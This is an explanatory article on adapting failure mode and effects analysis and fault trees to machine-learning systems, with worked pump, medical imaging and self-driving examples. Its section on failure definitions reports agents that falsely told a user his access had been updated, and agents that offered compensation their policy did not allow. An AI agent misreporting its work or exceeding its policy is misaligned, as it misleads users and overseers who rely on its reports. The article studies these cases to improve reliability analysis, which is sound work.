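# Failure mode and effects analysis and fault trees for AI systems

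## What FMEA and fault tree analysis are, and what they assume

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis to work out how a system could fail, ideally before it does. In an FMEA, the analyst lists each way that each part of the system could fail to do its job (a failure mode) and traces the effects on the whole system. In a fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with one unwanted event, such as a loss of cooling in a reactor, and works back to the combinations of causes that would produce it. Both methods were developed around hardware, and engineers now have to work out how far they apply to systems that contain machine learning. The National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists FMEA among the basic tools of safety engineering.

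*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the manual that the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission published for its analysts, describes FMEA as inductive and fault tree analysis as deductive. In an FMEA, the analyst supposes a particular fault and reasons forward to its effect on the system, whereas in fault tree analysis, the analyst supposes that the system has already failed and reasons backward to the causes, as an accident investigator does. Forward reasoning can reveal consequences that nobody had in mind at the start, but an FMEA normally considers one fault at a time, so analysts use fault trees to study combinations of faults.

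### Origins

The US armed forces developed an early form of FMEA in the 1940s to make munitions more reliable. Reliability engineers developed it further in the late 1950s while studying how malfunctions might affect military systems. An extended version, failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), also ranks failures by probability and severity.

Fault trees came slightly later. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models diagnose faults using fault trees, credits Bell Laboratories with introducing them in 1962 and Boeing with making them a practical tool for aerospace. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates their first use to 1961, on a missile launch control system. The International Electrotechnical Commission later standardized the method as IEC 61025.

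The two methods did not always advance together. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's revision of the 1981 manual, recounts that early in the Apollo programme someone calculated the probability of sending astronauts to the moon and bringing them back alive. The answer was unacceptably low, which discouraged NASA from making more such calculations, and the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry had taken up probabilistic methods some years earlier, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

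### One row of an FMEA

Take a plant that needs a steady flow of cooling water. A main pump supplies it, and if that pump stops, a backup pump should start. Both pumps draw on one power supply. The scores and probabilities given for this plant are invented for illustration. A complete FMEA would have many rows, at least one for each failure mode of each part. One of them might look like this:

| Part and function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Present control | S | O | D | RPN |
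|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup pump: supplies cooling water when the main pump stops | Does not start on demand | Bearing seizes while the pump stands idle | None while the main pump runs; no cooling water once it stops | Start test once a year | 8 | 4 | 7 | 224 |

The letters stand for three scores, which a team usually gives on a scale from 1 to 10. Severity (S) is how bad the effect is, occurrence (O) is how often the failure happens, and detection (D) is how likely the failure is to go unnoticed, so a high D means poor detection. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number (RPN), here 8 × 4 × 7 = 224. The RPN has no unit and means little on its own. Teams use it to decide which rows to deal with first, though it has well-known weaknesses even for that purpose.

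Each row should lead to a decision, such as having operators test the backup pump every month. A seized bearing could then stay hidden for a month at most, so the team might lower D from 7 to 3, which reduces the RPN to 96. Analysts can apply the same columns to a procedure in a process FMEA, which lists the steps in making a product instead of the product's parts.

Where failure data exist, the table can carry probabilities instead of scores, and can then be used to estimate how likely the system is to fail as well as to rank failure modes. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a system with two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 0.001. If the system fails only when both amplifiers fail, and they fail independently, its failure probability is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. In the example, however, only 90% of failures are "open" failures, which leave the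 other amplifier working. Another 5% are short circuits, and a short circuit in either amplifier brings down the whole system. The remaining 5% cover 28 other failure modes, which Vesely and colleagues conservatively treat as fatal to the system too. Each amplifier therefore contributes 0.00005 from short circuits and 0.00005 from the other modes. For the two amplifiers, this adds up to 0.0002, which is two hundred times the first estimate because it takes into account how each amplifier fails.

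The pump row shows a limit of this style of analysis, because the severity of the backup pump failing to start depends on the state of the main pump. Vesely and colleagues classify the loss of one of two redundant pumps as "marginal", but as "critical" if the other pump is already down. They also describe a double failure matrix, which tabulates every pair of failures, but consider it feasible only for fairly simple systems.

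### A fault tree with three causes

For the same plant, the unwanted event at the head of the tree, the top event, is that no cooling water arrives.

```
No cooling water arrives               (top event)
└── OR
    ├── Power supply fails             (basic event C)
    └── Both pumps fail
        └── AND
            ├── Main pump fails        (basic event A)
            └── Backup pump fails      (basic event B)
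```

The basic events are the causes that the analyst does not break down further. For example, the analyst does not need to ask why the main pump fails if data exist for the pump as a unit. Events A and B here cover only pump failures that are not caused by loss of power, because loss of power appears separately in the tree. Gates join the events. An AND gate's output occurs only if all of its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if at least one of them does.

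A cut set is any collection of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event would leave a set that is no longer enough. Loss of power and a failed main pump form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because loss of power is enough by itself. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {C} and {A, B}. To find them in a larger tree, the analyst can start at the top and replace each gate with its inputs, writing the inputs of an AND gate in one row and giving each input of an OR gate its own row. When only basic events remain, the analyst deletes every row that contains all the events of another row. A minimal cut set with a single event, like {C}, deserves immediate attention because that one failure can defeat the system no matter how many backups it has.

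So far the tree contains no numbers, and it is useful without them. If the analyst does have probabilities, two formulas carry them up the tree, on the condition that the events are independent:

P(A AND B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A OR B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

The second formula is 1 minus the probability that neither event occurs. Both formulas extend to gates with more inputs. Jahanian explains that the general rule for an AND gate multiplies P(A) by the probability of B *given that A has occurred*, and that the analyst can use P(B) instead only if A and B are independent.

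Suppose that when the plant needs cooling, the main pump is out of action with probability 0.01, the backup pump with probability 0.02 and the power supply with probability 0.001. Then both pumps are out with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The top event has probability 1 − (1 − 0.0002) × (1 − 0.001), which is just under 0.0012, or about one occasion in 830. Analysts often approximate this by adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, here 0.0002 + 0.001. For a tree built only from AND and OR gates, the sum can overstate the true value but never understate it, and the difference hardly matters when all the probabilities are small.

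The figure for the backup pump needs a word of explanation, because an idle pump can be broken for months before anybody finds out. Jahanian gives a formula for such hidden failures. If a part fails at a constant rate λ, and someone tests it at intervals of length τ and repairs it quickly, the average probability of finding it broken is

q = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ),

which is close to λτ/2 when λτ is small. A pump that fails five times per million hours and undergoes a test once a year (8,760 hours) has a q of about 0.02.

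With monthly tests, q drops to about 0.0018. This improvement cut the RPN of the FMEA row by more than half. In the tree, it lowers the probability of the top event by only about 15%, from 0.0012 to 0.00102, because most of the risk comes from the shared power supply, which the tests don't affect. A team that looked only at that row could easily spend its money in the wrong place.

Stamatelatos and colleagues observe that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events contribute significantly to the probability of the top event. Jahanian's worked example is a safety system with three sensors, a logic unit, a relay and two valves. One of its seven minimal cut sets, the failure of both valves, accounts for about 95% of the total.

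A fault tree contains only the faults that lead to its top event and, of those, only the ones that the analyst found credible. Other unwanted events need their own trees, but a few may be enough. Vesely and colleagues report that three trees covered the whole of the complex Minuteman missile system: one for an inadvertent programmed launch, one for accidental ignition of the motor and one for a launch caused by a fault.

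### What both methods take for granted

The pump example went smoothly because pumps suit the methods. An analyst who fills in the table or calculates the tree relies on the following:

- The system divides into parts with known functions.
- The analyst can list the ways in which each part may fail.
- Each part either works or fails.
- Failure rates are stable, and someone can measure them.
- Basic events are independent, unless the analyst has drawn a shared cause into the tree.

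None of these assumptions is strictly true even of hardware, as the handbooks acknowledge. Vesely and colleagues define a system as a collection of discrete elements that interact, but note that the analyst has to choose where the system ends and how finely to divide it. They also say it is simply impossible to identify every failure mode of a system of any complexity. A valve that opens halfway is hard to represent in a fault tree, which allows only "opens" and "does not open". Most fault tree software assumes constant failure rates as a convenient approximation. Failures may not be independent either. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of identical valves, which a single manufacturing defect can disable all at once.

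An incomplete list of events is especially misleading when a system has backups. Vesely and colleagues imagine an analyst who considers only events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and leaves out events beyond the boundary of the analysis with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The designers then duplicate the parts inside the boundary, and the calculated probability of failure falls to 1 in 1,000,000. The omitted events still have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than the analyst believes. Vesely and colleagues remark that a calculated probability like 10⁻¹⁶ shows only that the system will fail in some way that nobody considered.

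Engineers tolerate these defects because they have other information about the system. A pump, for example, comes with a drawing and a data sheet, and there are records of how thousands of similar pumps have failed.

### Why learned components are different

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Examples include large language models and the camera software that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car. In traditional design every component has a written functional specification, but for a learned component, as the National Academies put it, the specification is a set of training examples. That set can't cover every possible input, so the specification is always incomplete, and users have to trust the model to behave sensibly on inputs the examples don't cover.

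The assumption that parts have known functions fits neural networks poorly. A pump's motor, shaft and seal each have a function that a designer gave them, but no designer assigned functions to the numerical weights inside a neural network. Even the network as a whole may function differently from how it was intended to. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily on snow in the background to identify bears.

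Listing the failure modes is also harder, because many learned components operate in what the National Academies call open worlds, where new kinds of objects and situations keep appearing even under the operating conditions the designers planned for. "Works or fails" also describes such a component poorly, because it handles most inputs correctly and gets others wrong even when nothing in it is broken.

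The assumption of a stable, measurable failure rate can fail under distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it receives in use. The training data may omit some conditions, as when a model is trained on clear pictures of stop signs and then has to recognize them in fog. Developers may have trained the model in a simulation, often because real examples of rare and dangerous situations are hard to get, and the simulation may not match the world. The mix of cases may also change. The National Academies note that this last problem often arises when a hospital adopts a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital with very different patients. Statistical learning tends to achieve a low average error rate by doing worse on rare cases, so the error rate rises when those cases become common.

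A model's overall error rate depends on the mix of inputs it receives. Suppose that a model errs on 1% of ordinary inputs and on 20% of unusual ones. If 2% of the inputs are unusual, its overall error rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%. If 20% are unusual, the rate rises to 4.8%, even though the model hasn't changed or worn out. The 1.4% describes the model on one particular mix of inputs, whereas an engineer might treat five failures per million hours as a property of the pump itself. An analyst who writes a model's error rate beside a basic event therefore also needs to specify the inputs it applies to.

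The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful for AI models. Two models trained on similar data may well fail on the same inputs, so a second model is a weaker backup for the first than a second pump is for another pump.

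## Defining the system, its failures and its operating conditions

Before starting an FMEA or a fault tree, a team has to write down which system it is analysing, what counts as a failure and under what conditions the system will operate. A pump's data sheet contains most of this information, but a team analysing an AI system has to define it themselves. Anything they leave out at this stage will be missing from every later table and tree.

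### What a reliability claim needs

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability is valid only if it comes with evidence, a definition of failure and a statement of the operating conditions. The operating conditions cover the intended users, the mix of inputs, the tools the system relies on, and any drift or attack the team expects. The evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it expires when the system or its surroundings change materially.

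Pan and colleagues say that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability. Suppose a model answers 92% of a set of exam questions correctly. The exam counts every wrong answer equally, but a user may tolerate a spelling mistake and not an invented drug dose. The questions are not a sample of what users will ask. The score is evidence about the model in the exam, not about the same model connected to a hospital's records. The score alone therefore doesn't define the system, its failures or its operating conditions, all of which the claim needs.

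Pan and colleagues studied self-driving cars that four companies tested on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They define a failure as a "disengagement", meaning that the car leaves autonomous mode. Disengagements are easy to count, but the definition misses dangerous driving in which nobody takes over. The counts also need to be compared with the distance driven. Waymo recorded the most disengagements of the four companies, 224, but had the lowest rate, 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox recorded only 58, but its rate was seven times Waymo's.

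Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that anyone can yet meet these requirements for agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. An agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time, so it has no fixed mix of demands over which to calculate a failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues propose measuring agents' behaviour now while formalizing the definitions. Their objection is strongest against claims about agents in general. An agent that handles refunds for one airline, with a dozen tools and a written policy, comes much closer to having a fixed set of demands, which is a good reason to analyse a particular deployment rather than a model in the abstract.

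### What counts as a failure

Even a sound model gets some inputs wrong, so the team has to decide which errors count as failures. It can count every wrong output, which suits the yes-or-no events of a fault tree, or set a limit on the error rate, which suits an acceptance test but hides the single error that hurts somebody. How many errors are tolerable depends partly on who checks the output. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

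Quality also comes in degrees, so somebody has to choose where failure begins. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, scores each run and counts 0.75 or more as a pass. Its developers checked how much the threshold affected their ranking of models by success in three runs out of three, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80 gave rankings that correlated with the original at 0.89 or better, but at 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74. A team that sets its threshold by intuition should run the same check, because a stricter threshold may favour a different model.

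Where the team looks for failure matters even more. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or granting an employee access to software, then checked the company's databases against the correct result. In one run, a newly promoted employee with read-only access to an administration panel asked for permission to make changes. The software returned an error because he already had some access. The agent then told him that it had updated his access, but it hadn't.

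Across 12 models, about 81% of the failed runs included at least one action that changes records and ended with a tidy closing message. An evaluator who accepted those two signs as success would have counted these runs as successes. The true success rate over all the runs was 34%, but the evaluator would have reported 87% if every successful run also showed both signs.

A system can also reach the right result by a wrong process. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines 32 airline customer-service runs in which GPT-5 earned full marks but a language model acting as judge flagged a breach of procedure. A closer analysis confirmed breaches in 30 of them, including offers of compensation that the policy did not allow. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one breach in 48 of 58 full-mark runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a common one was sending the user text and calling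 a tool in the same message, which need not affect the outcome. If a team counts such minor breaches together with unauthorized payments, its failure rate will be hard to use.

Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure. Such failures are common in small language models: *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) finds flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers of the three it tests. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several models jointly judged another model's written solutions to competition mathematics problems. They found that correct solutions averaged about one defect each, but only 0.17 fatal defects, while wrong solutions averaged 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal.

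Written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. Pan and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation can be made up after the fact. It therefore makes sense to record faulty reasoning as a separate failure mode and to give it weight when something depends on the reasoning, for example when a reasoning step authorizes a payment or a physician reads the explanation before deciding.

Pan and colleagues also count it as a success when a system recognizes that it lacks support for an answer and declines or passes the case to a person. Under this rule alone, a system that declined everything would have a perfect record, so the team also needs a failure mode for declining cases that the system should handle.

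### Average success and repeated success

A language model can produce different outputs from the same input because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Rabanser and colleagues note that even with this randomness switched off, rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the load on the server can change the result. A failure definition therefore has to state whether succeeding once on an input is enough.

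Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent. The probability that it succeeds five times out of five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That holds for repeated runs of one task if the agent has a 90% chance on every task. Another agent might always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth. Its average is also 90%, but if someone picks a task at random and runs it five times, the probability of five successes is 90%. In general, with M tasks and a success probability of pᵢ on task i,

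success in all of k runs = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Mᵏ) / M.

If an agent's average success rate is 90%, its probability of completing the same task in all five of five runs is between 59% and 90%, depending on how its failures are spread across tasks. If the five runs are different tasks drawn at random from a large pool, the probability is 59% however the failures are spread. The team therefore has to know whether its users repeat one request or bring new ones.

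Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times, which makes it possible to separate steady failures from erratic ones:

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | In some runs | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |

Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on 48% of the tasks. If it had the same 66.5% chance of passing every task, it would have done so on only about 0.03% (0.665²⁰). GPT-5.4 has almost the same average but was erratic on two thirds of the tasks. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of audit work, shows an even sharper contrast between two models with similar averages. Kimi K3 passes 29% of single runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash passes 28%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash passes 18% of tasks in all eight runs, while Kimi K3's share rounds to zero.

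Consistent failures are easier to deal with than intermittent ones. Testers can find a task that fails every time, and the team can exclude it from the operating conditions or send it to a person. A task that fails one time in ten may well pass the test and fail in use. Readers often can't tell the two apart from published scores because, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many evaluations report only average success and too often base it on a single run.

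### Writing down the operating conditions

Take a model that marks possible tumours on PET/CT scans, which combine an X-ray image with a map of where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. A hospital's first statement might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Function | Marks possible tumours for a physician, who reads every scan |
| Users | Nuclear medicine physicians who have completed training on the tool |
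| Inputs | Scans of adult cancer patients from the hospital's two scanners, using the standard tracer |
| Outside the conditions | Children, other tracers, scans with missing slices |
| Failures | Leaves a reportable tumour unmarked; marks healthy tissue; delivers its result after the physician has signed the report |
| Period | One year, or until the model, a scanner or the reading procedure changes |

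The entry for inputs should also include the operational profile (how often each kind of scan arrives), because the model's error rate depends on it. Someone may still submit a scan outside the stated conditions, such as a child's scan when the system is specified for adults only, so the FMEA needs a row for that mistake and, ideally, a control that detects it.

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, want vendors to include a threat model in this statement. A threat model describes the goals, knowledge and capabilities of an attacker the vendor has tested the system against, including how far the attacker can alter an input. They argue that the hospital has to assume the worst if the vendor does not share its threat model.

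### Pipeline, outputs or workflow

The team still has to decide what to put in the rows. For the tumour model there are three candidates, and each leaves something out:

| What the team analyses | A typical failure mode | What this choice hides |
|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | Annotators overlook small tumours in the training scans | Errors on unusual scans when every pipeline step went as planned; the effect on patients |
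| Model's outputs | The model leaves a small tumour unmarked | Why it did so; whether anyone notices |
| Whole workflow, including people | The physician trusts the unmarked scan and reports no tumour | The origin of the error inside the model |

A developer who can change the training data will learn most from analyzing the pipeline. A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't change the data and may not be able to see it, but it can change who reads the scans and how.

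Some failures are visible only when the whole workflow is examined. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong, although no component appears to have failed when considered alone. An analyst who examined only the model's output might mark it as correct, because it matches the document the model received.

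### The process map from Bern

Mercolli and colleagues, who work at Bern University Hospital, chose the whole workflow. They adapted a method that a task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine had developed for radiation therapy. It starts with a process map, a drawing of the steps in order, and then uses FMEA and fault trees. Their simplified map for an imaging model has four steps:

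```
Acquire and process the image
        ↓
AI system marks organs or lesions
        ↓
Physicians interpret the result and decide
        ↓
Treatment
```

The model only advises and takes no direct action on the patient, so a wrong output can do harm only through a physician's decision. Mercolli and colleagues therefore ask for robustness from the whole clinical process, not from the software alone. They compare this with proton therapy, in which hospitals treat patients with particle accelerators that are often one-off prototypes and have almost countless parts, any of which may fail. Clinics manage this risk through the procedures around the machine. Bad outcomes in radiation therapy also often come from problems in the workflow rather than technical faults.

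The map also connects rows that a software analysis would keep separate. In the Bern FMEA, faulty AI output is the effect of a failure at the second step and a cause of faulty interpretation at the third, along with human error and poor reading conditions. The team can then consider remedies at either step, such as a better model, more time for reading or a second physician's signature.

This argument depends on physicians catching the model's errors, and the map cannot show that they do. A physician who relies on the model may look less carefully at scans it has not marked. Mercolli and colleagues also warn that the map's level of detail affects the risk analysis. They keep their own example simple, leaving out patient referral and the safe operation of the scanner, and they do not break down the transfer of data to the AI system. A hospital that copied the four boxes unchanged could overlook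 the risk of a scan being filed under the wrong patient's name.

### Signs of a badly set boundary

The clearest sign that an analysis is too coarse is a model that appears as a single box marked "wrong output". A missed tumour and a mark on healthy tissue have different effects, and the false mark is easier to notice. A physician can see it and dismiss it, but nothing on the screen points to a tumour the model missed. If both errors share a row, the team has to give them the same severity and detection scores. Even the Bern table divides "faulty model prediction" by cause (hardware failure, a model that is not robust, improper input), not by type of error.

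Another sign that the boundary is too narrow is that a person appears only as a control. If many rows in the table rely on "physician reviews the result" but no row covers a hurried or overtrusting review, the analysis excludes the part on which safety depends most. Leaving out anything else that can alter the system's behaviour is the same mistake. Pan and colleagues mention updated document collections, changed tool interfaces, ambiguous prompts and excessive permissions, any of which can undermine a capable model.

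A boundary can also be too wide. If the operating conditions are defined as "any request from any user", no test can represent them and no failure rate will mean much. The team then has to narrow the conditions or add a step that rejects requests the team has not analysed.

Tracing a known incident through the draft is a quick way to find such gaps. In the case of the newly promoted employee, an FMEA of the agent's messages would have a row for the false statement that his access had changed, but none for the error the agent ignored or the support ticket it failed to open.

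## Listing failure modes in the training pipeline and in a model's outputs

After setting the boundary of the analysis, the team can start on the failure mode column. For a learned component, it can list mistakes in the pipeline that produced the model, such as badly labelled images, or wrong outputs, such as a pedestrian the model doesn't detect. Most of the examples here come from self-driving vehicles, for which engineers have worked out both kinds of list in some detail. Car makers need these lists because, as the German automotive industry association VDA (2025) observes, risk analysts still mostly apply hardware methods to vehicle software, and even the latest version of FMEA has methodological limitations for software.

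### A process FMEA of the training pipeline

In *Introducing the ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) adapt process FMEA, which car makers use on production lines, to machine learning. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and one works at the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They treat the model as the product of a process and look for failures in each step. A presenter at Torc Robotics' *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* that year reasoned that a good process will produce a good model. That inference is safer for machined parts, which inspectors can measure against a drawing, than for neural networks.

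Schmitt and colleagues divide the pipeline into eleven steps and list several possible failures for each. This table gives one per step:

| Pipeline step | A possible failure | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The request omits data that the model needs | Define the problem clearly |
| 2. Collect data | Collection takes so long that the season changes | Set limits on season, place and time of day |
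| 3. Ingest data | Camera and laser scanner readings are out of step | Time-stamp and synchronize the readings |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt files go into training | Check the structure and type of data automatically |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standardize the cleaning procedure |
| 6. Train model | The model fits quirks of its training data (overfitting) | Compare performance across different subsets of the data |
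| 7. Tune model | The tuned model does poorly on new data | Evaluate it on a separate data set |
| 8. Analyze model | The team relies on a single metric | Use several metrics |
| 9. Deploy model | The team can't undo a faulty release | Build in a way to return to an earlier version |
| 10. Validate model | The test data depend on the training data | Collect an independent test set |
| 11. Analyze model feedback | Performance drifts and nobody notices | Monitor the data and set safety indicators |

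Deployment comes before validation because "deploying" here means fitting the model to the vehicle's processor, which has much less memory and computing power than the cloud servers. A presenter at the Torc event explained that this effectively produces a new model, so the team has to test it again before it goes on the road.

The failure at step 10 is easy to cause by accident. A vehicle's camera records many nearly identical images every second. If the team randomly assigns individual images to training or testing, most test images will closely match one in the training set, and the model will score much better than it would on an unfamiliar street. Assigning all the images from a journey to the same set avoids this.

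The 2025 list has no separate step for labelling, although people have to mark the pedestrians in the training images and can make mistakes. Schmitt and colleagues mention cleaning faulty labels as an example under preprocessing. A team that adopts the list should make labelling a separate step, because it involves quite different people, tools and mistakes from scaling or formatting data.

### From guide word to control

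To find failure modes within a step, analysts apply prompts called guide words, such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little", to what the step is meant to do. The technique comes from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which chemical engineers ask, for example, what would happen if a pipe had no flow, too much flow or reverse flow. It also works for software, and VDA demonstrates it on an app that opens a car's doors.

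Most columns in Schmitt and colleagues' template are standard for a process FMEA: guide word, effect on the larger system or customer, the three scores, RPN, recommended action and owner. They changed and prefilled four columns: the pipeline step, the failure mode, its causes in the pipeline, and the current best practice or control. They match the cause column to the "effects" column of an ordinary process FMEA, but this looks like a mistake, since the template has a separate column for effects.

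The rows for "Preprocess data" show how the columns connect:

| Guide word | Failure mode | Cause | Best practice or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Insufficient data preprocessing | Poor handling of missing values, which can introduce bias | Standardize data cleaning |
| Incorrect | Insufficient data preprocessing | Incorrect normalization or scaling, which can distort relationships in the data | Automate feature engineering |
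| Too little | Insufficient data preprocessing | Inadequate feature engineering, which can lower performance | Document transformations |

Normalization and scaling put numbers from different sources into a common range, and feature engineering means choosing and constructing the model's inputs.

These rows are a good start for a discussion but too vague for a finished analysis. All three guide words lead to the same failure mode, so only the cause column distinguishes the rows. Two of the controls also fit their causes poorly. An automatic feature-generation tool doesn't check whether somebody scaled the data correctly, and documentation helps engineers find a mistake later but doesn't make it less likely. The same weakness appears elsewhere in the paper, which proposes data quality checks to control delays in data ingestion.

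An analyst can improve the "incorrect" row by naming a specific mistake. Suppose the training software divides the brightness of each pixel, a number from 0 to 255, by 255, so that the model learns from numbers between 0 and 1. If the software in the vehicle omits the division, every number that reaches the model is 255 times too large. The row could then read:

| Guide word | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Control |
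|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Vehicle software scales images differently from training software | Two teams wrote the scaling code separately | Detector misses objects or reports objects that aren't there | Run the same images through both programs and compare the results |

The control now tests for the stated failure, and the team can decide whether the test is good enough.

If a template comes with the controls already filled in, a hurried team may also leave them in place without following them. The column describes "current" practice, but these entries are only recommendations. The team would then give the row a low detection score based on a check that nobody carries out. For every control it keeps, the team should record who performs it and where the results are.

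The team can't fill in the severity column from the pipeline alone either. A data engineer who finds wrongly scaled images can't judge how bad the consequences are without knowing what the vehicle does with the model's output. At the Torc event, a presenter explained that severity scores come down from the FMEA of the whole system, while occurrence scores go up from the parts. The presenters also stressed that the method doesn't replace a hazard analysis.

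### Evidence that the pipeline method helps

In 2025 the method was a proposal. Schmitt and colleagues wrote that it still needed a proof of concept to demonstrate its benefits. At the virtual event, they called the paper conceptual and reported that Torc had spent several months trying the method on a model.

*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) follows this up with applications to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. It adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses hazards at the level of the whole system, providing the missing source of severity scores. It also adds the missing labelling step, which covers constructing the ground truth (the answers that the team treats as correct) or the reward signals from which the model learns. The paper introduces scoring criteria specific to machine learning because the traditional ones had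 proved ambiguous.

The paper now describes the method as "proven", which is a stronger claim than applications of this kind can support. They can show that development teams are able to use the method and find it helpful. Showing that it makes models safer would require comparing the faults it uncovers with those similar teams find without it, or comparing the resulting models in use.

A safety engineer can't learn what a vehicle might do wrong from a pipeline table alone, even a thorough one, and more applications of the method won't change that. "Incomplete training data" is a plausible entry for almost any model, but it doesn't show whether the model will miss children, wheelchair users or people carrying umbrellas. To find that out, the engineer has to look at the model's outputs.

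### Failure modes of an object detector

An object detector takes an image and reports which objects are in it and where. Its failure modes follow from its function. As *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* explains, the FMEA guidelines that the American and German car industries published together in 2019 start from what an element is supposed to do. The function of a vehicle's detector might be to report every road user and obstacle near the vehicle's path, and nothing else, with the right class and position, in time to act and consistently from one image to the next. If the analyst negates each part of that sentence, six failure modes result:

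| Failure mode | Possible effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Missed object | The vehicle doesn't brake for a pedestrian |
| Phantom object | The vehicle brakes hard on a clear road, and the car behind may hit it |
| Wrong class | The detector reports a pedestrian as a post, so the vehicle assumes that the "post" will stay where it is |
| Wrong position | The detector places a cyclist in the next lane, so the vehicle doesn't slow down |
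| Late output | Braking starts late; at 50 km/h, a delay of 0.2 seconds costs about 2.8 metres |
| Unstable output | An object appears and disappears, so the vehicle brakes and releases repeatedly or ignores the object as noise |

The same failure mode can be dangerous or harmless. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, note that a missed or phantom vehicle may be hazardous nearby and benign far away. An analyst can work out where the difference lies. If v is the vehicle's speed, t the time before the brakes act and a the deceleration, the vehicle needs a distance of

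d = v × t + v² / (2a)

to stop. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with half a second before the brakes act and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, d is about 21 metres. If the detector misses a pedestrian at 80 metres and picks them up at 40, the vehicle can still stop in time. If it picks them up only at 15 metres, the vehicle will still be going at about 32 km/h when it reaches them. "Missed pedestrian" therefore needs at least two rows, one for pedestrians whom the detector finds before the stopping distance and one for those whom it finds later or never.

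The order of the errors also matters. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2024) describes errors as sequences over time and classifies their patterns. Suppose a vehicle follows a motorcycle at 50 km/h for 30 seconds, and its detector, which processes ten images per second, misses the motorcycle in 30 of the 300 images. The tracking software can bridge each gap of a tenth of a second if the misses are isolated. If all 30 come in a row, the detector misses the motorcycle for three seconds, in which the vehicle travels about 42 metres. The detector's error rate is 10% in both cases, so a table that lists only errors in single images would not distinguish them.

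These links between output and effect have to hold for the specific vehicle's design, since another vehicle might have a radar that catches what the camera misses. Salay and colleagues offer a template for a safety argument that connects requirements on the perception component to vehicle-level safety. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives a complete example of a safety case for the learned component of an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. The system is a demonstrator that runs in a simulator under narrow operating conditions, and its developers released both the system and the safety case for reuse.

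### Classification FMEA

In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki proposed an early version of the output-based approach, which they called classification FMEA (CFMEA), for the perception components of automated vehicles. The survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a way to identify the failure modes of perception models and the associated level of risk.

For a classifier, a failure mode is a particular confusion: the object belongs to one class and the model reports another. A model with n classes has n × (n − 1) possible confusions. If the analyst adds "nothing" as a class, missed objects and phantoms fit into the same scheme. The following severity scores are invented to show how such a table might look for a model that distinguishes pedestrians, cyclists and posts:

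| What is there | Model reports pedestrian | Model reports cyclist | Model reports post | Model reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | correct | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Cyclist | 5 | correct | 9 | 10 |
| Post | 2 | 2 | correct | 6 |
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 3 | correct |

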